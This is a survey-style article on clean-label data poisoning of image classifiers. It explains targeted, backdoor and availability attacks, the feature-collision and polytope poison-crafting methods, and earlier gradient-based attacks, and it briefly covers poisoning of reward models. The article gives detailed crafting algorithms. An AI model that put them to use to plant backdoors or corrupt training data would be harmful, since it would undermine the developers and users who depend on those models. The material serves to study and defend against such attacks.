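# Clean-label and meta-learning attacks that poison neural network training data, compared with backdoor and availability attacks

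## Poisoning attacks, their goals and the clean-label condition

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker chose. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Most research now concerns neural networks that classify images, partly because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

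Outsiders can reach training data because developers take so much of it from the web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its 400 million images) by buying expired domains that the collection still indexed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Crude poisoning has already happened in public. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users. Clean-label attacks are subtler because their poisons (the training examples that the attacker altered or added) look ordinary and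 carry the right label.

### The model and its training

An image classifier is a function $F(x,\theta)$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the weights $\theta$, which are often millions of numbers. To train the classifier, the developer picks a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which is small when the correct label gets a high score and large otherwise, and searches for weights that make the average loss over the training set low.

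The standard search method is stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short step the opposite way and repeats with a new batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a full run may take 200 epochs. A training example, poisoned or not, affects the final model only through the gradients it contributes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, point out that examples the model gets wrong weigh more heavily in these updates, which gives an attacker a reason to make poisons hard to classify.

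Each layer of the network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer is a simple linear classifier whose only input is the activations of the layer before it. Those activations are the image's position in feature space. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same position there, and the last layer will then give them the same label.

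How well an attacker can know the victim's feature space depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. In the lightest option, the victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer on new data. The feature space stays fixed, and an attacker who can download the same network knows it exactly. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from pretrained weights but updates all of them, so the poisons themselves can shift the feature space they were built for. From-scratch training starts from random weights, so the victim's feature space does not yet exist when the attacker makes the poisons. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), uses "fine-tuning" only for the frozen case, while other researchers use it for both, so a success "in fine-tuning" can refer to either setting.

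### Three goals

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical security system that sorts images of luggage. An attacker can modify a small part of its training set, but a human checks every image before training. What the attacker can achieve depends on the goal of the attack.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the system to classify one particular image, the picture of their own suitcase, as safe. This image is called the target, and the attacker does not alter it at the checkpoint. The system still handles everyone else's luggage as usual and its accuracy on the validation data looks normal, so the operators have no reason for suspicion before the suitcase goes through, and probably none afterwards. However, the attacker has to know the target in advance. Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks built for specific test images should not be expected to work on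 others, even of the same class.

A backdoor attack does not have that requirement. The attacker poisons the training set so that the model links a trigger, such as a small sticker, with the label "safe". The trained model then labels any suitcase with the sticker as safe, including suitcases nobody had in mind during training. However, someone has to put the sticker on the suitcase. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

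An availability attack aims to make the whole system unreliable. The attacker wants the scanner to misjudge luggage in general rather than one particular suitcase, raising alarms over harmless bags and missing dangerous ones until the airport stops relying on it. This is the easiest of these attacks to notice because the scanner's overall accuracy falls.

Poisoning attacks differ from evasion, the better-known attack in which the model is trained on unpoisoned data and the attacker alters the input at test time, for instance by adding faint noise to the luggage image. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion does not work when the attacker cannot alter the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer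 cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can add to the filter's training data by sending mail to people inside the organisation that trains it.

| Attack | Attacker alters training data | Attacker alters the test input | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Yes | No | One or a few chosen inputs get the attacker's label |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding the trigger | Any input with the trigger gets the attacker's label |
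| Availability | Yes | No | Accuracy falls on ordinary inputs |
| Evasion (not poisoning) | No | Yes | The altered input gets a wrong label |

Security researchers group targeted and backdoor attacks together as integrity attacks. Availability attacks are also called "indiscriminate" or "untargeted", and Schwarzschild and colleagues call targeted attacks "triggerless". The boundary between targeted and backdoor attacks is partly a convention. An attacker could aim at a hundred chosen suitcases as well as at one, and Geiping and colleagues describe their own targeted attack as a backdoor that a single image triggers. A firmer distinction, shown in the table's third column, is whether the attacker must be present in some form at test time.

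Success rates also measure different things for targeted attacks and backdoors. Each trial of a targeted attack uses a new target, a new set of poisons and a newly trained victim model. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) count a trial as a success only if the victim gives the target the attacker's chosen label, not just any wrong label. For backdoors, Turner and colleagues add the trigger to test images from the other classes and report the share that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A targeted attack with an 80% success rate therefore worked on eight in ten victim models, each tested on one image, while the same rate for a backdoor may come from a single model tested on many triggered images.

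### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

What would the best possible set of poisons be? For a targeted attack the question has a compact mathematical form. Let the training set hold $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, and let the attacker add a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to the $i$-th image. The target is $x^t$ and the attacker's wrong label for it is $y^{\text{adv}}$. In essentially the notation of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker wants to solve

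$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta^*(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

with $\Delta_i=0$ for all but $P$ of the images, and no pixel value in any $\Delta_i$ larger than $\varepsilon$.

The upper line is the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained model gives the target the attacker's label. The lower line is the ordinary training loss, which the victim minimises by choosing weights that fit the data, without knowing about the attacker. The attacker acts first and can influence $\theta^*$ only through the images. This is a bilevel problem, since one optimisation sits inside another. The other goals fit the same frame with a different upper line. An availability attacker maximises the loss on ordinary test images, and a backdoor attacker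 minimises the loss of the chosen label over many images that carry the trigger.

Researchers can solve the problem more or less directly for small models, and have done so for support vector machines and logistic regression. It is harder for deep networks. To improve a poison by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how changing one pixel would alter the adversarial loss after training, and that effect depends on every weight update along the way. Huang and colleagues put the number of updates in their setting at about 100,000. Differentiating through all of them takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, because errors grow with each step.

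The attack is also difficult because a victim who trains from scratch uses random starting weights and a random order of batches, which the attacker doesn't know. Poisons that are optimal for one run may do little in the next. Huang and colleagues saw this when they crafted poisons on a single surrogate model, a stand-in network under the attacker's control. The poisons suited that network's weights at that moment in its training but failed to steer freshly initialised networks. An attacker therefore needs poisons that work reasonably well across many training runs, a requirement the formula does not quite capture.

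*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the poisoning, the training steps and the final test as one optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the provably worst attack. The models had a single linear layer, and the datasets had between 80 and 320 training examples. On a toy set of 100 points in the plane, the solver could prove within an hour that an attack was optimal only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels, and the result applies only to one fixed initialisation and data order. All attacks that work on deep networks are approximations, although *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes one that directly optimises an availability objective for a 12-epoch training run.

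### What "clean-label" requires

Targeted poisoning would be easy if the attacker could choose the labels. The attacker could add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. The victim's training loss would then include the adversarial loss, so ordinary training would reduce it. Deep networks have enough capacity to memorise arbitrary labels, so the model would learn the wrong label for the target and still classify other inputs correctly. Shafahi and colleagues call this a straightforward one-shot attack. It requires no optimisation by the attacker and no knowledge of the network.

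This attack fails if someone checks the labels and marks the suitcase correctly. In many pipelines the attacker supplies only the raw input, and a reviewer or an external process supplies the label. Antivirus software, for example, often labels the files used to train a malware detector. The question is then what an attacker can still do when every label is correct.

A training example is clean-label if an honest annotator, shown the poison by itself, would give it the label it carries. Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term in this sense, for images that appear correctly labelled to an expert observer, and Turner and colleagues use "label-consistent" for the same thing. Others define the term more loosely. NIST defines clean-label attacks by the attacker's lack of control over labels, while Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use the term for attacks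 that change the input and leave the original label alone. Under that last definition, a picture of a frog scrambled beyond recognition but still labelled "frog" would count as clean-label, even though no annotator would give it that label.

Asking people to judge every poison is slow, so researchers mostly use a perturbation bound instead. A poison starts from a natural photograph, called the base image, and no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$ on the scale from 0 to 255. A common choice is $\varepsilon=8$, about 3% of the range. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. The bound is easy to enforce and applies the same limit to different attacks, but it does not directly test what a person sees, which is what the clean-label definition depends on.

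A poison image with a faint overlay of the target can keep a correct label while far exceeding the bound on pixel changes. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack in *Poison Frogs!* owed much of its success to overlaying the target on every poison at 30% opacity. This can shift a pixel by up to 76 levels, more than nine times what a bound of 8 allows, yet an annotator would most likely still label a frog with a faint aeroplane over it as a frog. Researchers disagree about whether to call this clean-label. Geiping and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Poison Frogs!*, list such watermarking among the easily detected schemes that they contrast with clean-label attacks.

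A heavily distorted image always violates the perturbation bound, but whether its label still fits depends on the distortion. A cat can remain perfectly recognisable under coarse grain or a strange colour cast. If an annotator can no longer tell what the picture shows, the label doesn't match anything recognisable in it, and the poison is not clean-label. Schwarzschild and colleagues found some poisons of this kind among published "clean-label" attacks.

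The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it alters what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a goldfinch photograph that still shows a goldfinch after random noise is added, even though the noise has the same overall magnitude as replacing the bird with a pineapple. The paper also reports a test of bounded changes to 100 handwritten digits. With a bound of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an automated method made people see a different digit in 21% of the images, and changes made by hand did so in 26%. At a bound of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

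A bound on the perturbation does not by itself guarantee that the label stays correct. However, 0.3 is a large bound, about 76 levels out of 255, and a few strokes can turn one digit into another. On photographs, poisons within $\varepsilon=8$ will probably keep their correct label nearly always, but this bound is stricter than necessary because it also excludes visible changes that no annotator would mind. Clean-label poisons can be noticeable. A bird with a black-and-white patch in the corner is correctly labelled "bird", but a reviewer may still question the patch.

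The label condition is also independent of the attacker's goal. Targeted, backdoor and availability attacks all have clean-label versions, so the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats goals and labels as separate dimensions. The condition restricts the attacker most in targeted attacks, which are trivial without it.

### Budget, knowledge and scale

The poison budget is the number $P$ of examples that the attacker may alter, or that number as a share of the training set. Sosnin and colleagues limit the attacker by how many examples may change, how far each input may move, and how far each label may move. Their version of a clean-label attack allows no label changes, and pure label flipping allows no input changes. Papers on targeted attacks usually use budgets below 1%. An earlier attack that Shafahi and colleagues cite needed poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every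 batch, which an attacker who only puts images on the web cannot arrange.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box covers everything between. White-box knowledge can be complete when the victim uses frozen features, because the attacker may have the exact weights the victim will use. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker would also have to predict the victim's random numbers. Geiping and colleagues start with a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture but not the starting weights, the batch order or the random crops and flips commonly applied to training images. Most black-box poisoning relies on transfer, in which the attacker crafts poisons on a surrogate model and hopes they work on a victim model of another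 design. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has a ResNet-18 network, and the black-box tests use two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2.

Nearly all of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog, ship and airplane. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) still uses it for its main experiments. The dataset is small enough that a researcher can retrain a network a hundred times to measure one success rate. A budget of 1% is 500 poisons. Attackers usually take all their base images from one class, which has 5,000 training images, so one in ten images in that class is a poison. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the attacker can adjust about 1.5 million values, each by up to 8 levels.

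Schwarzschild and colleagues use only 2,500 of the training images in the frozen-feature regime, so the same 1% is 25 poisons. ImageNet, the large benchmark, has roughly 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues poison 0.1% of them, or nearly 1,300 images, about as many as one class contains.

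## Feature collision: poisons that the network confuses with the target

The bilevel problem becomes much easier when the victim trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, because the attacker can then know the victim's feature space exactly. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, alters it slightly until its features match those of the fish, and leaves it in the training data with its correct label, "dog". Once the last layer learns to label this poison "dog", it will probably label the fish "dog" too. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

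### The objective and the algorithm

Let $f(x)$ be the position of image $x$ in feature space, $t$ the target and $b$ the base image. The poison is the solution of

$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the poison has the target's features, and the second is small when the poison looks like the base image. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily visible change is penalized. The formula does not include the victim's training, so the attacker only has to work with distances in a known feature space, which is easier than predicting what the trained model will do.

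A one-dimensional example shows how a small change to the input can cause a large change in the features. Let an image be a single number, with $f(x)=10x$, a base image at 0, a target whose feature is 1, and $\beta=25$. The attacker minimises $(10x-1)^2+25x^2$. The derivative is $250x-20$, so the minimum is at $x=0.08$. Moving the input by 0.08 moves the feature from 0 to 0.8, four fifths of the way to the target's feature.

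With only one pixel, the target would have to be 0.1, which is already close to the base. Real images have thousands of pixels, and the network discards most of what they contain. We can model this by adding a second pixel that does not affect $f$, with the target at $(0.1, 5)$ and the base at $(0,0)$. The best poison is now $(0.08, 0)$, which looks nothing like the target but is close to it in feature space.

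For a deep network Shafahi and colleagues start from the base image and alternate between two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\nabla_x\|f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\|_2^2,\qquad x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

The first is an ordinary gradient step of size $\lambda$, which changes the pixels so that the features move towards the target's. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the base image, which pulls the picture back towards its original appearance. (Strictly, this average corresponds to a penalty of $\beta/2$ rather than $\beta$. The difference hardly matters, since the attacker adjusts $\beta$ until the poison looks realistic.)

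The penalty discourages visible changes but does not forbid them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated one of the original experiments, the method made an image of a cat unrecognisable. The remedy is to drop the penalty and clip every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the base image after each step.

### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet that represents each image with 2,048 features. They froze all of it except the last layer, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. They then targeted each of 1,099 test photographs in turn, making a single poison for it, adding the poison to the 1,800 clean photographs and retraining the last layer from random weights. They stopped adjusting each poison after 1,000 steps or once it came within 3 units of the target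 in feature space, a threshold based on the smallest distance between any two training images.

All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when the researchers replaced the penalty with a bound of 2 levels out of 255 on the change to each pixel value, so very small changes to the images can be enough in this setting.

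The attack works by moving the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the classifier switches from "fish" to "dog". A poison labeled "dog" and made for a fish target starts on the fish side, close to the target. Training rotates the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, as its label requires, and the target ends up there too. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch, so the attack depends little on how long the victim trains.

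However, the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples. Shafahi and colleagues caution that this is why they could reach 100% success, and that transfer learning does not generally allow it. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can fit every label as long as the data contain no duplicates, so the victim was certain to learn the poison's label. With many more examples than weights, the best fit may misclassify a few examples, and a single poison labeled "dog" whose features lie deep among the fish could easily be one of them. The attack also succeeded on all 100 targets in a test that added 900 cats as a third class, but the classifier still had more weights than examples, because each class has its own set of weights.

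An earlier attack on the same task worked less often. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a small edit to one training image would change the loss on a test image after retraining. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, and a target $t$ with its correct label $y_t$, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(t,y_t;\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,y;\hat\theta),$$

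where $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The rightmost factor describes how each pixel of $x$ affects the gradient that $x$ contributes to training. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this into a shift of the final weights, and the leftmost factor converts the shift into a change in the target's loss. Unlike collision, this is a direct approximation to the bilevel problem. It works best when the training loss has a single lowest point, and training only a linear last layer comes close to that ideal.

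Koh and Liang changed a training image's pixels in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. Editing one training image was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of 591 test images, or 57%. Editing two was enough for 77%, and editing ten was enough for all but one. They expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows. They also found that ambiguous training images make good poisons. One edit to a photograph containing both a dog and a fish changed the prediction on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

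Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%, but the conditions differed. Koh and Liang allowed only edits so small that the image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values, so saving it as an ordinary image file would erase them. Shafahi and colleagues describe this limit as a bound of 2 levels, which is looser than the actual limit. They also added a new image to the training set instead of editing one already there. Collision is probably the stronger attack on this task, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

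The influence attack also produced large feature changes, although it was not designed to. Koh and Liang found that their edits moved a training image by less than 1% of the average distance from an image to its class centre when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in InceptionV3's features.

### When every layer trains

The same attack fails when the victim updates all the weights. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a scaled-down AlexNet, an older image network, which they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then trained for ten more epochs with a poison added. Before the extra training, the poison, a frog, and the target, an airplane, overlapped in feature space as intended. The extra training moved the poison back among the frogs, left the target among the airplanes, and barely moved the decision boundary.

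The collision relied on a flaw in the network's early layers, which amplified a faint pixel pattern on the frog into the features of an airplane. With those layers frozen, the last layer can fit the poison only by moving the boundary. When the early layers can change, training on a single poison corrects the flaw instead, and the network again extracts the features of a frog from it. Adversarial training is a defence that does much the same on purpose, by training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

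To keep the poison and the target close in feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into the base image before crafting the poison. This replaced $b$ with $\gamma t+(1-\gamma)b$, with the opacity $\gamma$ set at 30% in their main tests. The overlay gives the poison some of the target's visual content, which is harder for the network to filter out than an artificial pixel pattern. They also made 50 poisons from 50 different base images, so that the network had to separate the target from frogs of many shapes and colours that all contain a trace of it, instead of learning a single distinction.

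With 50 poisons, the attack made the network label birds as dogs in about 60% of trials. Each setting had only 30 trials, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points. For airplanes labelled as frogs, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified with the least confidence, so an attacker who can choose among targets evidently does better with an unusual one.

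Even in these successful attacks, the boundary turned by no more than fractions of a degree. Instead, as training pulled the poisons back towards the frogs in feature space, the target moved with them. In a further test on one target, Shafahi and colleagues removed the optimisation, the varied bases and the overlay in turn, and the attack failed each time. Huang and colleagues later reran the comparison and also found that collision failed without the overlay.

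The experiment was also easier than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the extra training reused the network's pretraining data plus the poisons, so the attacker was in effect tampering with the training set for only the last few epochs. A victim who adapts a network to a new task usually trains it on different data.

The overlay makes the attack easier to see. Shafahi and colleagues judge that a 30% opacity overlay is often hard to make out on 32-by-32-pixel images, while a 50% overlay is noticeable. They concede that the frogs made for airplane targets do not always look clean, though the dogs made for bird targets look better. They argue that a reviewer who does not know the target, and does not see the poisons side by side, would be unlikely to flag them. That is plausible for one image, but someone who arranged the frogs in a grid might notice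 the same faint airplane in 50 of them. They suggest hiding the target in the scene instead, for example as an airplane in the sky behind a frog, or as Bob in a group photograph correctly labelled "Alice".

### Surrounding the target

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, argue that feature collision is too strict because all of a poison's features must match the target's. This puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on a single image, and the optimiser often meets them by making the target visible in the poison. When they made poisons from photographs of hooks to attack a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

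Closeness to the target is not sufficient either. A collision works if the poison is nearer to the target than to the decision boundary. If the boundary passes between them, the attack fails, even when the poison is the target's nearest neighbour in the training set. This can easily happen when the victim's feature space differs slightly from the attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. For two points it is a segment, for three a triangle, and in general a polytope. They prove that a target lies in the hull of the poisons' features if and only if every linear classifier that gives all the poisons their label also gives that label to the target. The region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore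 convex, so if it contains all the poisons, it also contains their hull and any target inside it. If the target is outside the hull, a flat boundary between the target and the nearest point of the hull can separate the target from all the poisons, so at least one classifier labels the poisons correctly and the target differently.

For $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ with base images $b_1,\dots,b_k$ and a single known network, the attack solves

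$$\min_{\{p_j\},\{c_j\}}\ \frac{\big\|f(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j f(p_j)\big\|^2}{2\,\|f(t)\|^2}\quad\text{with}\quad c_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1,\ \ \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features, and the attacker is free to choose the weights $c_j$. The optimiser finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the images, clips them to the bound, and repeats. In the experiments, the attackers did not have access to the victim's network, so they summed this loss over an ensemble of surrogate models.

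Zhu and colleagues targeted 50 frog images, one at a time, by poisoning five ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels, three times the usual 8. With frozen features, feature collision succeeded at most 50% of the time against each of eight victim networks, while Convex Polytope succeeded close to 50% of the time or more against most of them. These rates are lower than the 100% on InceptionV3 because the attacker no longer knew the victim's weights.

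The method still has a weakness. Its loss is zero as soon as the target is anywhere inside the hull, so the optimiser has no reason to move it any deeper. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that the target tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the attacker's and the victim's feature spaces can push it out. Their attack fixes all the weights at $1/k$, which places the target at the poisons' centre of mass:

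$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac{\big\|f(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_j)\big\|^2}{2\,\|f(t)\|^2}\quad\text{with}\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The difference between the three attacks is easy to check in a one-dimensional feature space with the target at 1 and two poisons. The table omits constant factors, and for collision it adds the two poisons' squared distances from the target.

| Features of the two poisons | Collision loss | Convex Polytope loss | Bullseye Polytope loss |
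|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 1.95 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.2025 |

Convex Polytope does not distinguish between the three rows. But if both poisons lie 0.1 higher relative to the target in the victim's network, the pair at 0.5 and 1.5 moves to 0.6 and 1.6 and still encloses the target at 1, while the pair at 0.95 and 1.95 moves to 1.05 and 2.05 and no longer does.

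The table also settles a small dispute. Zhu and colleagues describe collision with several poisons as the special case of their method in which all weights equal $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this, since collision pulls each poison towards the target separately, while equal weights constrain only the average. Write $\bar f$ for the average of the poisons' features. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|f(p_j)-f(t)\|^2=k\,\|\bar f-f(t)\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|f(p_j)-\bar f\|^2 .$$

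Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term on the right. Feature collision also penalises the second term, the spread of the poisons, which leaves room around the target inside the poisons' convex hull.

In the setting that Zhu and colleagues had used, with frozen features, Bullseye Polytope raised the success rate by 7.44 percentage points over Convex Polytope, averaged over the victims and the course of crafting. This result is for a variant that averages three random passes through each surrogate. Speed improved more, with the basic version crafting five poisons in 47 minutes, compared with 1,002 minutes for Convex Polytope, because it does not search for weights. The attack can also average over several views of one target object.

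Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the central position helps or merely fixing the weights does, by trying nine other sets of fixed weights, from very unequal to nearly equal. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially against unfamiliar architectures, which supports the geometric explanation.

The guarantee about the hull requires the victim to assign every poison to the class on its label, which often fails to happen in practice. With five poisons, the victims did so for only about 84% of them. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures involved clean frogs in the fine-tuning set that lay very close to the target. These kept the target in its own class and sometimes caused the victim to put poisons in that class too. More poisons can outnumber such neighbours, and success rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. A larger perturbation helped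 less. Success rose from 33% at a bound of 0.03, close to the usual 8 levels, to 42.5% at 0.1, where the noise is plainly visible.

### Does collision need fixed features?

Critics of these attacks, including some of their inventors, argue that feature collision works only if the victim's features hardly change. According to Huang and colleagues, the attacker must know the feature extractor, and training on the poisons must not alter it much. This argument depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

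Almost by definition, a collision exists only relative to a particular network, since two different pictures coincide only in the features that some network computes. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the method is impractical for an attacker who does not know the feature extractor in detail. The polytope results weaken that conclusion, because poisons crafted on a group of surrogate networks often surrounded the target in networks the attacker had never seen. The networks still need to be somewhat similar, and how similar depends on how much room the poisons leave around the target.

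Another claim is that training on the poisons undoes the collision. The experiment with one frog is good evidence for this, and so is Convex Polytope's near-total failure when its poisons surrounded the target only in the last layer's features and the victim then trained every layer. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by surrounding the target at several depths of the network, which raised success above 60% against every architecture in their surrogate ensemble. With the same change, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by 18.25 points, and by 26.75 in the variant with three passes. Neither had much success against GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates. Fine-tuning from pretrained weights evidently changes the features enough to defeat a simple collision but not always a broader one. Zhao and colleagues add that the poisons' effect gradually wears off if the victim later retrains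 the network on new clean data.

A network trained from scratch does not inherit the collision and may place the poisons elsewhere in feature space. Huang and colleagues trained victim networks from scratch on collision poisons meant to make the network classify birds as dogs, and the success rate was 0% at every poison budget they tried.

In one counterexample, from tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes than CIFAR-10, while plain collision succeeded in 4%. There were only 25 trials, but 11 successes are too many to attribute to chance. The victim had the same architecture as the attacker's network, which may have led it to learn similar features, but that cannot fully explain the result. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate averaged 2.33% over three architectures, one of which matched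 the attacker's, so the rate for the matching architecture was at most about 7%.

The fixed-features argument therefore correctly explains why the attacker loses any guarantee, and it predicts the failure of plain collision well. But an attack of this family can still work on a newly trained network if the victim's final features keep the poisons around the target, as the features of separately trained networks sometimes do.

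Many systems still keep their features fixed, so the original attack still applies to them. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies collision to reward models, which score generated images so that a text-to-image system can learn from human preferences. Most of these models process images with a frozen or partly frozen encoder such as CLIP, a public network trained on pictures and captions. The attacker makes an image that looks harmless but has the features of an unwanted concept, and the reward model learns to score that concept highly when a chosen prompt appears. Collision and Bullseye Polytope are also still standard attacks for testing new defences, and *SAGE* uses both. Because the poisons lie among images of another class in feature space, defenders can look for them with nearest-neighbour filters.

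## MetaPoison: crafting poisons by looking ahead through training

Unlike feature collision, MetaPoison accounts for a small part of the victim's training when crafting poisons. Huang and colleagues train a surrogate network on the poisons for two steps, check how this changes its prediction for the target, and adjust the poisons' pixels to push that prediction further towards the attacker's label. They do this on many surrogates at different stages of training. Earlier attacks had also differentiated through training, but they had barely affected deep networks.

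### From support vector machines to back-gradients

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) carried out an availability attack on support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They copied an example, flipped its label, and moved it step by step in whichever direction most increased the model's loss on a validation set. Because they flipped the label, the attack was not clean-label.

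The hard part was finding that direction, because the trained model changes whenever the poison moves. Biggio and colleagues used the equations that the model satisfies at its optimum. These equations must still hold after a tiny move of the poison, so the attacker can use them to calculate the model's change directly. In the runs they show, with 100 training images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, a single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

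The same reasoning works for other models trained to an exact optimum, and its general form gives the influence formula that Koh and Liang used. The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with 450,000 weights, the matrix that the formula inverts has about 200 billion entries, although there are ways to avoid writing it out. The formula also holds only at an optimum, and developers usually stop training a network before it reaches one.

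In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues differentiated through a training run stopped after a fixed number of steps, rather than requiring the exact optimum. To avoid storing the weights from every step, they ran gradient descent in reverse, recomputing each earlier set of weights from the later one. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams had used the same technique in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) to tune training settings such as the step size. They also used it to optimise the training images themselves, as a poisoner would, but with a benign objective. Starting from ten blank images, one per digit, they adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on them would do well on real digits.

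Back-gradient optimisation worked on simple models. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it to attack logistic regression on handwritten digits, looking through 60 training steps, and almost doubled the error rate with poisons that made up less than 6% of the training data. They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights by adding 10 poisons to 1,000 training images. The error rose slightly but not significantly, while the same attack on logistic regression raised it from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case.

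Huang and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the classical approach fails on deep networks. The evidence is thin because it comes from three digit classes and five random splits of the data. The attack also aimed to raise overall error, which is hard. MetaPoison raises overall error by only a few percentage points when given the same goal, so the 2017 attack may have failed as much because of its goal as because of its method.

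### Borrowing from meta-learning

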